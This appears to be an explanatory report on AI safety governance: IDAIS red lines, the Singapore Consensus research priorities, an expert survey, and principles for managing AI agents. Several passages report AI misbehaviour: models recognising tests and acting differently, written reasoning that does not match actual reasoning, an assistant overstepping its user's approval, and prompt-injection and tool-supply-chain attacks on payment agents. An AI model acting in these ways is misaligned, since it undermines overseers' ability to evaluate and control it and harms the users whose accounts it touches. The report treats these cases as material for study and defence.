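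*Beijing, 2024.* In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the scientists specified what those red lines should be. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
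- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The other four lines depend on the fifth, because a regulator can't enforce them against a system that hides what it can do. The wording leaves a lot undefined, including when help with a weapon becomes "substantial" and when an increase in power is "undue". Developers can test before release whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but whether it will seek power depends on how it behaves later, perhaps in situations that testers didn't anticipate.

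In Venice in 2024, the IDAIS scientists turned to enforcement. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* has three main proposals. The first is for states to prepare together for emergencies through an international body that would connect their AI safety authorities. The second is a "Safety Assurance Framework", in which developers must demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross red lines such as those from Beijing. This puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the *Science* paper does. The third is independent research into ways to verify that developers and states are keeping to the rules.

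Verification matters more in an agreement between rival countries than in a domestic law because neither country can enforce the rules inside the other. The signatories' proposals, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggest that states could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. States could do this without a world government, but it would affect only companies that want to sell abroad, and states may be tempted to use it against foreign competitors that have broken no rule.

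The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The scientists again called for red lines. *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the World AI Conference held in Shanghai that month, reports that they also wanted research into AI that is "safe by design". Such research aims to build systems whose basic structure makes them safe, so that safety doesn't depend on filters and other safeguards that developers add later and users may get around. In 2025 this was still a research goal, which nobody could have complied with as a rule.

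The latest meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the scientists and governance experts drafted the statement together over the three days and signed it. This was quicker than the rounds of written comments behind *The Singapore Consensus*, though the organisers may have brought a draft. Working in one room makes it easier to settle disputes over wording but leaves little time to consult anyone else.

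Signatories of the IDAIS London Declaration warned that non-state groups with limited technical skills could gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year if current trends continue. They called for governments to protect critical infrastructure, for developers to strengthen the safeguards on frontier models, and for better ways to evaluate what models can do. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, these priorities cover both cyberattacks and biological misuse. The signatories saw events in cybersecurity as a warning about biological risks and about a possible loss of control over AI.

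This is a marked change from the 2024 Beijing statement, in which the scientists wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Two years later they expected such abilities to spread and asked societies to prepare. They may not have abandoned the red line, since a country can forbid a capability and still defend itself against people who obtain it. But the new priorities suggest they no longer counted on the prohibition to work in time. Their forecast also gives a date, which is rare in these statements, so it should be possible to judge by April 2027 whether they were right.

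## How does the Singapore Consensus set its research priorities?

The Singapore Consensus drew its research priorities from rounds of comments on a draft. Neither edition (2025 or 2026) mentions a vote or a score. Readers can therefore see which topics a wide range of experts consider worthwhile, but not which ones most of them would put first. The 2026 edition stresses three priorities, though its contributors acknowledge that they don't all agree on how to rank the research.

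The joint papers and statements call for companies and governments to spend much more on safety research. The Singapore Consensus gives a far longer list of possible topics for that research.

### How the two editions came about

The first edition resulted from a one-day conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, staff of several governments' AI safety institutes, and academics from China and the West. Singapore AISI announced the report on 8 May.

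The organisers could be this quick because the planning committee had drafted much of the text before the conference. It based the draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities, 13 of which Singapore AISI names. These include documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as the *Science* paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Participants therefore started from published ideas and had to ask the drafters to add any others.

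The Singapore Consensus turns the gaps in knowledge described in the *International AI Safety Report* into research topics. Bengio chairs that report, which about 30 governments back. For example, the report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early against a new risk may waste effort on unnecessary measures, but those that wait for clear evidence may act too late. In response, the 2025 Consensus recommends research on the methods that engineers in nuclear safety and aviation use to estimate the risk of accidents that haven't happened yet. Few people were using these methods for AI at the time.

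The Singapore Consensus treats disagreement about whether people will lose control of AI as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. It quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, according to which some experts considered loss of control within several years implausible, while others considered it likely. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and someone who thinks it is imminent could both support such research, because each would expect the results to confirm their view.

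The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, from 13 countries. Singapore AISI published the new edition in July, with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The writers started from the 2025 text and again revised it after comments from all the participants. The 14-member steering committee consisted of the eight planners from 2025 and six new people, among them Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The 2026 contributors included people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which appear in the 2025 list of contributors. This gives the second edition a somewhat broader base, although its contributors acknowledge that they represent only some parts of the world and wrote in English.

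### What does agreement mean without a vote?

According to Singapore AISI, the organisers of the 2025 conference wanted to find research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable" and to prioritise them. Rounds of comments are a good way to find such areas because a participant who dislikes a passage can explain why, and the writers can often fix it, whereas a low survey score doesn't show the reason for the objection. But comments don't produce a ranking. If 90 participants care deeply about one topic and 30 care mildly about another, both topics can get paragraphs of the same length.

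The 2026 contributors write in their conclusion that a high level of agreement on priorities encouraged them, but that not all of them "agree on how to best prioritise the research objectives". They seem to have agreed more on what belongs on the list than on its order. Nobody outside the process can tell how large the disagreement was or which topics it concerned.

Topics can also disappear without explanation. The 2025 edition had sections on metrology (the science of measurement) and on editing a trained model to change one behaviour. The 2026 edition has neither, though the introduction to its chapter on development still mentions model editing. Perhaps the writers cut them only to save space. If the organisers had collected scores in both years, readers could check whether experts had lost interest in these topics.

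The lack of a count matters most for the boldest claims. The 2026 contributors warn that a major biological attack with the help of AI "may be possible within months or years". Some of them may have let that sentence pass because they cared more about other parts of the text, so the long list of names at the front of the report doesn't show that they all believe it.

### Three areas in 2025, four in 2026

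Both editions follow the principle of defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing a disaster.

| Area | Aim of the research | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Find out how likely and how severe a harm is | Tests for dangerous capabilities, studies of AI's effects on users, secure access for auditors |
| Development | Build systems that do what people intend | Filtering of training data, protection against attacks by users |
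| Control | Keep a system in check while it runs | Monitoring, ways for people to step in |
| Societal resilience (a separate area since 2026) | Limit the damage when safeguards fail | Incident reporting, faster repairs to critical software |

The areas overlap. For example, a developer might put a filter around a language model to block questions about biological weapons. The filter belongs to development if it counts as part of the system, but to control if the system is only the model.

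Societal resilience grew from one paragraph at the end of the 2025 chapter on control to its own chapter in 2026. The new chapter also took over monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, such as research on tracing where a harmful model came from. The contributors made the change because incidents of misuse and malfunction had increased, which showed that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. They cite an estimate that the number of realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The increase is clear, although its size must partly reflect a small starting number.

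The same contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, those incidents mainly suggest that companies had too little incentive to use known safeguards, a problem for legislators more than for researchers. The contributors accept this and call for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods. Their case for resilience is strongest where no reliable safeguard exists yet, or where nobody foresaw the failure.

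### The three priorities of the 2026 edition

One priority is to prevent misuse and prepare for it. According to Singapore AISI, new AI models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software by over 1,000%. Attackers can exploit these flaws, but defenders can use the same models to find and fix them. The contributors therefore want research on AI tools that favour defenders and on ways to distribute fixes quickly.

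They also report that AI models do better than experts with PhDs on some tests of chemical and biological knowledge that people could misuse. A high test score doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help, so the contributors want more uplift studies, which measure that help more directly. They cite *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Newer models may help more than the mid-2025 models in the trial, but the result shows that test scores can be a poor guide to practical help.

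Another priority concerns AI systems that resist or undermine oversight. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, so their staff may struggle to understand how the supervision works. The contributors want tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use, and ways to check whether an AI supervisor is trustworthy. They also warn that better methods for overseeing very capable systems could help companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

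The remaining priority is the safety of open-weight models, which had a much smaller place in 2025.

The contributors chose the three priorities because of developments over the previous year. This approach favours problems that have recently grown. It is more likely to pass over slow, long-term research, such as work on mathematical guarantees that a system is safe.

### Research priorities by policy area

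A note for policymakers near the front of the 2026 edition sorts the research into seven policy areas.

| Policy area | Some of the research recommended |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of offensive abilities, tools that favour defenders |
| Biological and chemical security | Uplift studies, shared filters for training data, screening of DNA orders |
| Child safety and image-based abuse | Detection tools, studies of how often children suffer harm |
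| Mental health and consumer protection | Ways to stop models from reinforcing harmful beliefs, trials of effects on mental health |
| AI agents in the economy | Controlled environments for agents, defences against hidden instructions |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model can do after deliberate retraining for harm |
| Loss of control and automated AI development | Tests that still work when a model recognises them, clear red lines |

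The contributors consider the science of child safety comparatively mature, and think the bigger problem is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

The note introduces its items as the directions that experts "judge most urgent", but doesn't explain which experts judged this or how. The list is also very broad, with cross-references to 16 of the main report's 21 topics. The other five are truthfulness, cooperation among AI agents, quantitative guarantees of safety, research into how models work internally, and infrastructure and institutions for agents. Leaving these out is the closest the contributors come to naming less urgent topics, though it may only mean that some topics are harder to explain to policymakers.

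### Open-weight models in both editions

The 2025 edition had no section on open-weight models and discussed them mainly in a paragraph on tampering. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, so the developer has to protect it against changes to its parameters as well as against clever prompts. According to Singapore AISI, the best protections at the time were very limited, and a user could often undo them with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data, each step being one small adjustment of the model's parameters. The contributors suggested changing how developers train models from the start, or teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. A separate paragraph covered ways to trace a model's origin.

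By 2026, open-weight models had their own section and policy area and were among the three emphasized priorities. Singapore AISI reports that they were three to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks. Developers of closed models had recently classified some of their models as high-risk for cyber and biological misuse and added safeguards. Open models with similar abilities would soon follow, but without reliable safeguards. People who run a model on their own computers can switch off the filters around it, and nobody can recall a model once it has spread.

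Filtering the training data is the most effective known approach. The contributors cite a 2025 study in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards before training a model. This made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as post-training methods did. Researchers don't yet know which other abilities they could keep out of a model this way.

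Unlearning, which removes knowledge from a finished model, works much less well. The best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which a determined attacker can easily run. The 2025 edition gave a figure of dozens of steps, but the two figures may not be comparable. Unlearning's low rating in the survey by Uuk and colleagues is consistent with its place in the Singapore Consensus, since a promising method that doesn't work yet is a natural subject for research.

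The contributors also want better ways to estimate the most harm an open model could do after malicious retraining, something few developers test before release. Because preventing misuse is so difficult, they recommend research on how societies can withstand it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The Singapore Consensus doesn't settle the most disputed question, which is whether companies should release some models openly at all. It says that some models might enable serious misuse if anyone could download them, and that keeping others closed might hold back open science or concentrate power. But it doesn't explain how to tell which models belong in which group. Its contributors include people from Alibaba and Meta, which have released open-weight models, and from Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. They would probably have found it hard to agree on a rule about releases.

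### What can rivals share?

Companies and countries that compete in AI have reasons to keep their research secret. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus argue that some safety research is an exception, and call it an "area of mutual interest". Harm from AI can cross borders, and one notorious accident could make people everywhere distrust the technology. Some safety research also gives a competitor little advantage, so rivals could share it without losing much, and all of them would benefit. The Consensus compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety.

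The definition of these areas changed slightly, from research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely" in the 2025 edition to work with "minimal downside risks" for collaborating developers in the 2026 edition. The newer wording is easier to defend, but it gives a company less reason to act, because sharing something may carry little risk and still not be worth the trouble.

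Shared filters for training data are probably the best example. No developer benefits from having child sexual abuse material or instructions for biological weapons in its training data, and a filter is easy to share with other developers. The 2026 contributors also list risk thresholds, incident reporting, the safety of open-weight models, and hardware that could prove a company is keeping its commitments without revealing its secrets.

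The contributors support the argument by citing *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). That paper is more cautious and describes four risks of such cooperation.

- It could make AI in general more capable. For example, training models on human feedback makes them safer but also improves their performance.
- It could help a rival catch up.
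- It could reveal secrets. Two countries can't easily study how AI might attack their digital infrastructure without telling each other how that infrastructure works.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The team then looked at how these risks apply to four kinds of work. They judged it easier for rivals to cooperate on shared protocols and on verification. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know, and verification means checking claims about an AI system. Cooperating on shared infrastructure and evaluations seemed harder, though the team didn't advise against it. Evaluations of dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge, for example, involve information that matters to national security.

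The Singapore contributors cite this paper for cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. That list includes one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues considered harder. The 2025 edition also warned that, although a company may want to tell others that a new system poses a global risk, methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. In 2026 the contributors called tests of dangerous capabilities an area of shared global interest, and the warning no longer appears in that passage.

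Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, both countries clearly benefited, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Little AI safety research is likely to meet both conditions. Still, researchers in the United States and China work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, while their governments have cooperated much less on AI.

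The comparison with aviation also has a weakness. Aircraft manufacturers work under regulators and official accident investigators, so they can't keep a crash secret, but an AI company can often keep an incident quiet. If it reports the incident, it bears the embarrassment and legal risk alone, while its competitors learn from it. A shared interest in incident reporting may therefore achieve little without a law or a binding agreement.

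### A survey that ranked research topics

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranked research areas by score. For *Expert Survey*, Joe O'Brien, Jeremy Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 (about 10%) did.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The team called the average answers "importance" and "tractability" and multiplied them to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the top five areas, with the number of answers in brackets.

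| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for CBRN risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

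The team asked respondents to rate only areas they knew, so each area received about five assessments on average, and 29 areas received too few to rank. With so few answers, a single response can change the rankings considerably. If one of the three people who rated the importance of predicting new capabilities had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have fallen from first place to sixth. Two of the 15 areas the team listed as most promising also score below its stated minimum of 4 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many, which seems right.

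Even so, the scores contain information that the Singapore Consensus lacks. Access control and interface hardening, which limit who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. That might make them a poor choice for a funder with $10 million but a good starting point for a government with a much larger budget.

Multiplying importance by tractability hides differences between research areas. Research into how language models reason scored 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability, while applying interpretability methods scored 4.38 and 4.00. Both have a promise score of 17.5, but they would suit different funders. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* avoids this problem by listing the ten most important areas of AI security separately from the ten most cost-effective. The most cost-effective areas are basics that the field lacks, such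 as shared resources and assessment protocols. The most important tend to require deep technical research or action by governments and large institutions, and many are also among the hardest.

The survey and the Singapore Consensus share many priorities. Testing for dangerous capabilities and deception did well in the survey, as did monitoring AI agents, and the 2026 contributors stress them too. Some of this overlap may exist because both teams drew on a 2024 overview of safety problems by Anwar and colleagues.

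### Is the list too broad to be useful?

Few people seem to have criticised the breadth of the Singapore Consensus directly. The closest to a criticism is in *Expert Survey*, where O'Brien and colleagues list the 2025 edition among several high-quality overviews that don't try to rank research directions. They argue that without a ranking, funders and newcomers may follow the most visible labs and currently popular approaches, and neglect work that would achieve more. They had their own ranking to promote, but their point is fair. Almost any AI safety researcher could find their work among the 21 topics of the 2026 edition. A funder can use the list to check that a proposal addresses a recognised problem, but it offers little help in choosing between two good proposals.

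*Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's website, is more favourable and calls the 2025 edition "a globally aligned research roadmap". The edition does give researchers in different countries a common set of topics and terms, but it mostly doesn't show what to do first, as a roadmap normally would.

A broad list has advantages too. Nobody can be sure which approaches will work, so funding only the five top-ranked topics might neglect one that turns out to be needed. A strict ranking would also have forced people from rival companies and countries to settle their disagreements, which might have prevented them from producing a joint text.

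The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research on general-purpose AI and excludes research on AI policy. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the 2025 edition leaves out political questions on purpose, which probably made agreement easier. But the 2026 contributors doubt that a lack of scientific progress is the main obstacle to managing the risks of AI. They write that market incentives failed to prevent some prominent incidents that researchers had predicted and known how to avoid for years. If they are right, some of the most useful research would be about how to change those incentives, which is outside the scope of their list.

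## What practices does the 2026 Singapore report recommend for AI agents?

Singapore AISI's *Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management*, published with the 2026 Singapore Consensus, sets out ten principles for AI agents. In short, companies should give an agent only the access it needs, keep a record of what it does, test it before and after release, and make sure people can stop it. Unlike the main report, which lists research topics, the companion report covers what companies that build and use agents should do now. It rates the controls that come from ordinary computer security as the most mature, and those for groups of interacting agents as among the least mature.

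### What is an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts by itself to achieve a complex goal. The 2026 Singapore report uses a definition from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that lists four abilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. For example, a chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, while an agent can also send it, read the reply and change the order.

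A person can notice a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and then couldn't undo the removal.

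Agents are also more dangerous than chatbots when an attacker manipulates them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. A chatbot that follows them may write something false, but an agent may send files or money.

Suppose a company's agent reads emails from suppliers, checks each invoice against the original order, and pays it from the company's bank account. Each principle would require the company to do something different.

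### Design and development

Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent has only the access it needs for its current task, and that access changes with the task. The invoice agent could read invoices and prepare payments, but it couldn't open payroll files or change a supplier's bank details. The contributors cite OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which by default has no network access and can edit files only in its current workspace.

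The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes what could happen without such limits. In its example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to save effort. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm, because the logs attribute these actions to the trusted agent.

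*Traceable identity* means people can find out which agent acted, and on whose authority. Each agent has its own verifiable identifier, and its credentials expire, cover only certain actions and don't work for other agents. The invoice agent would identify itself to the bank as an agent acting for the finance department, instead of logging in as the finance director. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can check that they came from the agent.

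An agent also needs *auditability*, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it did. Google's approach is to log an agent's inputs, the tools it used, the results and, where feasible, its intermediate reasoning. If the company paid an invoice twice, its accountants could see whether the agent had misread the invoice number or repeated a payment that seemed to fail. Google also wants companies to secure the logs, since they may contain sensitive data. But logs can't replace tight permissions, because in the procurement scenario the logs would look normal even though they recorded every fraudulent payment.

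### Testing and deployment

*Validated deployment* means a company sets criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent. The criteria depend on how independently the agent works, what it can do and how sensitive its work is. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends starting with compulsory human oversight. For example, the invoice agent might only propose payments in its first months. AWS also recommends designing the system to reduce the agent's independence automatically after a security problem.

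Tests need to cover more than whether the agent finishes its task. Singapore's and South Korea's AI safety institutes tested agents on 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer service. According to the web page for Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, agents could complete a task and still mishandle data. An invoice agent might pay the right amount but reveal one supplier's prices to another.

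*Adversarial resilience* is an agent's ability to withstand attacks, and its operators' ability to detect them and recover. For example, someone could send the company an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay a different account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends simulating attacks on the outside services an agent depends on, and attacks that insert malicious code during its development. Testers have to keep inventing attacks, because a defence that stops known ones may fail against new ones.

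*Multi-agent stability* is resilience against failures caused by interactions between agents, which can happen even if each agent seems safe by itself. Suppose one agent reads invoices, another matches them to orders and a third pays them. If the first agent mistakes 10,000 yen for 10,000 dollars, the others may act on the figure without checking it. Anthropic's service for managing agents limits how many can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work to each other. These limits would contain the damage from a runaway chain of agents, but they wouldn't catch the wrong currency. The paying agent would have to do that by checking the amount against the original order.

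### Operation and monitoring

An agent can change after a company approves it, because it stores memories and takes in new information. *Runtime assurance* means checking that it still behaves as it did in the tests. If the invoice agent's memory falsely records that a supplier has changed banks, for example, payments could go to the wrong account for months. Tencent Cloud runs each session on a separate virtual machine and clears the memory at the end. This would delete the false record, but also anything useful the agent had learned. The report also recommends saving checkpoints of an agent's memory, so that operators can restore an earlier version, and monitoring that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

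*Interruptibility* means that people can pause, redirect or stop an agent and reverse its actions, and that the agent can't interfere with these controls. In AGENTSAFE, a framework from IBM, the response depends on how serious the problem is, and ranges from limiting how often the agent can use its tools to shutting it down permanently. Reversing an action is often harder than stopping the agent. For example, stopping an agent doesn't recover money it has already sent, so a company might hold each payment for a day before sending it.

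Even a complete log may not show why the invoice agent paid a bill that the company was disputing. *Legibility* means that people can understand an agent's decisions as well as reconstruct them. A group of major Chinese developers has promised to alert users to critical operations as they happen, instead of only recording them. However, explanations can mislead, and the report cites Anthropic research suggesting that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual reasoning.

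*Human oversight* means that people make the decisions at certain points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. The company with the invoice agent could require a person to approve large payments and any payment to a new account.

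Asking for approval of every payment might make the company less safe. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic has also found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but interrupt them more often. These users may have learned when to step in, though the finding doesn't show that they catch the mistakes that matter.

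The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company following this advice might let the agent match invoices to orders but leave payments to its staff. The ten principles set no such limit, and the contributors instead want stricter controls where the risk is higher.

### Which principles are well established?

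The contributors found the strongest agreement in design and development, on both the principles and the technical practices. They call least privilege "one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus". The rule is old in computer security, so developers can adapt existing tools.

Governments and standards bodies also commonly demand legibility from AI in general. But the usual methods for explaining a model's output work less well for an agent that takes many steps, so no one yet knows how to meet this demand fully for agents.

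Testing and deployment have fewer established methods, and multi-agent stability is among the newest of the ten principles. Researchers have argued that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group. To check for this, companies would have to test their agents together, which they may resist to protect commercial secrets.

Supply chains are another weak area. An agent's supply chain includes its tools, their descriptions, and services that run on other companies' computers. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker could exploit this by writing a persuasive description for a harmful invoice scanner. Singapore AISI reports that current practices only partly address risky connections and configuration errors.

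The report also deliberately leaves out some problems. Its controls are for agents that malfunction or that someone misuses or takes over, not for agents that work as their developers built them but effectively pursue the wrong goals. It also doesn't cover how to retire an agent safely, for instance by cancelling its credentials and ending its background tasks.

Singapore's government was still reviewing its own frameworks in October 2026 to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). A month later, a minister told parliament that the government was working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards, as reported in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

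### Where did the evidence come from?

The contributors used research papers, developers' documentation and the risk frameworks of leading AI companies to find out what companies do, and laws, standards and official guidance to find out what authorities want. They treated it as a sign of convergence when several sources independently used or recommended the same principle. The draft then went through rounds of comments, as the main report did.

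When companies converge on a practice, that often shows it is feasible, but not that it works, since companies can copy each other or share a mistaken assumption. The 2026 Singapore report gives no figures for how much harm any practice prevents and describes its findings as exploratory.

Much of the evidence consists of companies' descriptions of their own products and plans. Some of it comes from responses by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to a US government consultation on the security of agents, where companies have an obvious reason to present their methods as adequate. Employees of several of these companies also contributed to the report. A company's description is fairly good evidence that a control exists, but weaker evidence that customers turn it on or that it stops a determined attacker. Admissions of weakness, such as the warnings about approval fatigue, are more credible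 because they don't make the companies look good.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025.

- For 25 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23, the team found no information on testing by third parties.
- Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them.
- Only nine had documented isolation from other systems.
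- Only ChatGPT's agent signed its web requests cryptographically, while six agents imitated ordinary human web traffic.

A safeguard can exist without public documentation, and Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents themselves. Even so, the examples in the companion report probably show the industry's better practices, not its typical ones. The contributors cite the index as evidence of the rapid growth in agents, but don't mention these gaps there.

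### Who is responsible for what?

No single company controls everything that affects an agent's behaviour, so the contributors divide the work.

| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Test the model against attacks before release, and tell others when it changes significantly |
| Agent developers | Build the permission limits, logs, stop controls and explanations |
| Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to use | Decide what the agent may do in their setting, and when a person must approve |
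| Cloud providers | Supply isolated environments, credentials that work only there, and security scans |
| Outside evaluators | Check independently that agents meet the criteria for deployment |

Agent developers and deployers have tasks under all ten principles, cloud providers under four and model developers under two.

Other tasks fall to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. For instance, the organisation that coordinates a group of agents has to keep their logs consistent. This is sensible, but it may not settle a dispute. If agents from different companies jointly approve a wrong payment, it can be hard to tell which agent caused the error, and each company has a reason to blame the others.

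The contributors also hold open-source projects responsible for some of the controls, but the guidance under the ten principles gives these projects no specific tasks. A project that builds an agent presumably has an agent developer's duties, but it loses control of the software once people download it, so much of the work falls to deployers. Huawei Cloud warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, so an attacker who takes over the agent controls the whole machine. It recommends isolating the agent on a private network and cautions deployers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". A small firm that used OpenClaw for its invoices would have to set up these protections itself, probably with less expertise than the large companies whose practices the report describes.

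## Which actions have funders listed as likely to help?

Philanthropic funders have most often listed research on making AI safe, research on which policies would help, and training for people who could do this work. Since 2023 some have also named specific policies, such as licences for frontier models and off-switches for data centres. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Until 2023 its staff named very few policy goals, because they often couldn't tell whether a policy would do good or harm.

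### Karnofsky's robustly helpful actions

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. His 2021 post *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes two ways of thinking about AI, and an action that looks vital in one can look harmful in the other. People who take the "caution" frame mainly fear that developers will build powerful AI too hastily, so they want slower progress and more trust between the great powers. People who take the "competition" frame care most about which country or company builds it first, and may want to speed up the one they trust.

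Karnofsky gave serious weight to both frames but expected competition to get too much attention. People tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are, he argued, and helping one's own side to win is exciting and often lucrative. He then listed actions that seemed valuable in either case:

- technical research on alignment, such as work on understanding how AI systems reason
- research on open strategic questions, such as how hard alignment will be and how soon transformative AI will arrive (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did)
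- helping governments and societies to have more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders
- spreading ideas and building communities, so that more people in AI labs and governments take the risks seriously.

These actions seem likely to help, but they could also have bad side effects. Karnofsky gave training AI systems on human feedback as an example of alignment research, but Bucknall and colleagues later pointed out that it also makes models perform better. Telling more people that AI could remake the world may also attract some who want to build it first.

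The list contains no laws or company practices, and Karnofsky added donations only with a question mark. He thought that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not solve the problem, because too few people were working on it and they didn't know what to do. He cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%. In *Call to Vigilance*, the last piece in the series, he therefore asked readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise to learn about AI and move into careers where they might help later.

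### Why the funder had no list of policies

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because its expectations about the effects of such goals were still changing. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress in AI might make politics less hostile by making everyone richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

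Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning that nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative. He uses invented numbers to show why it matters so much to a funder. One $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. A second $1 million grant has the same chance of success but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000.

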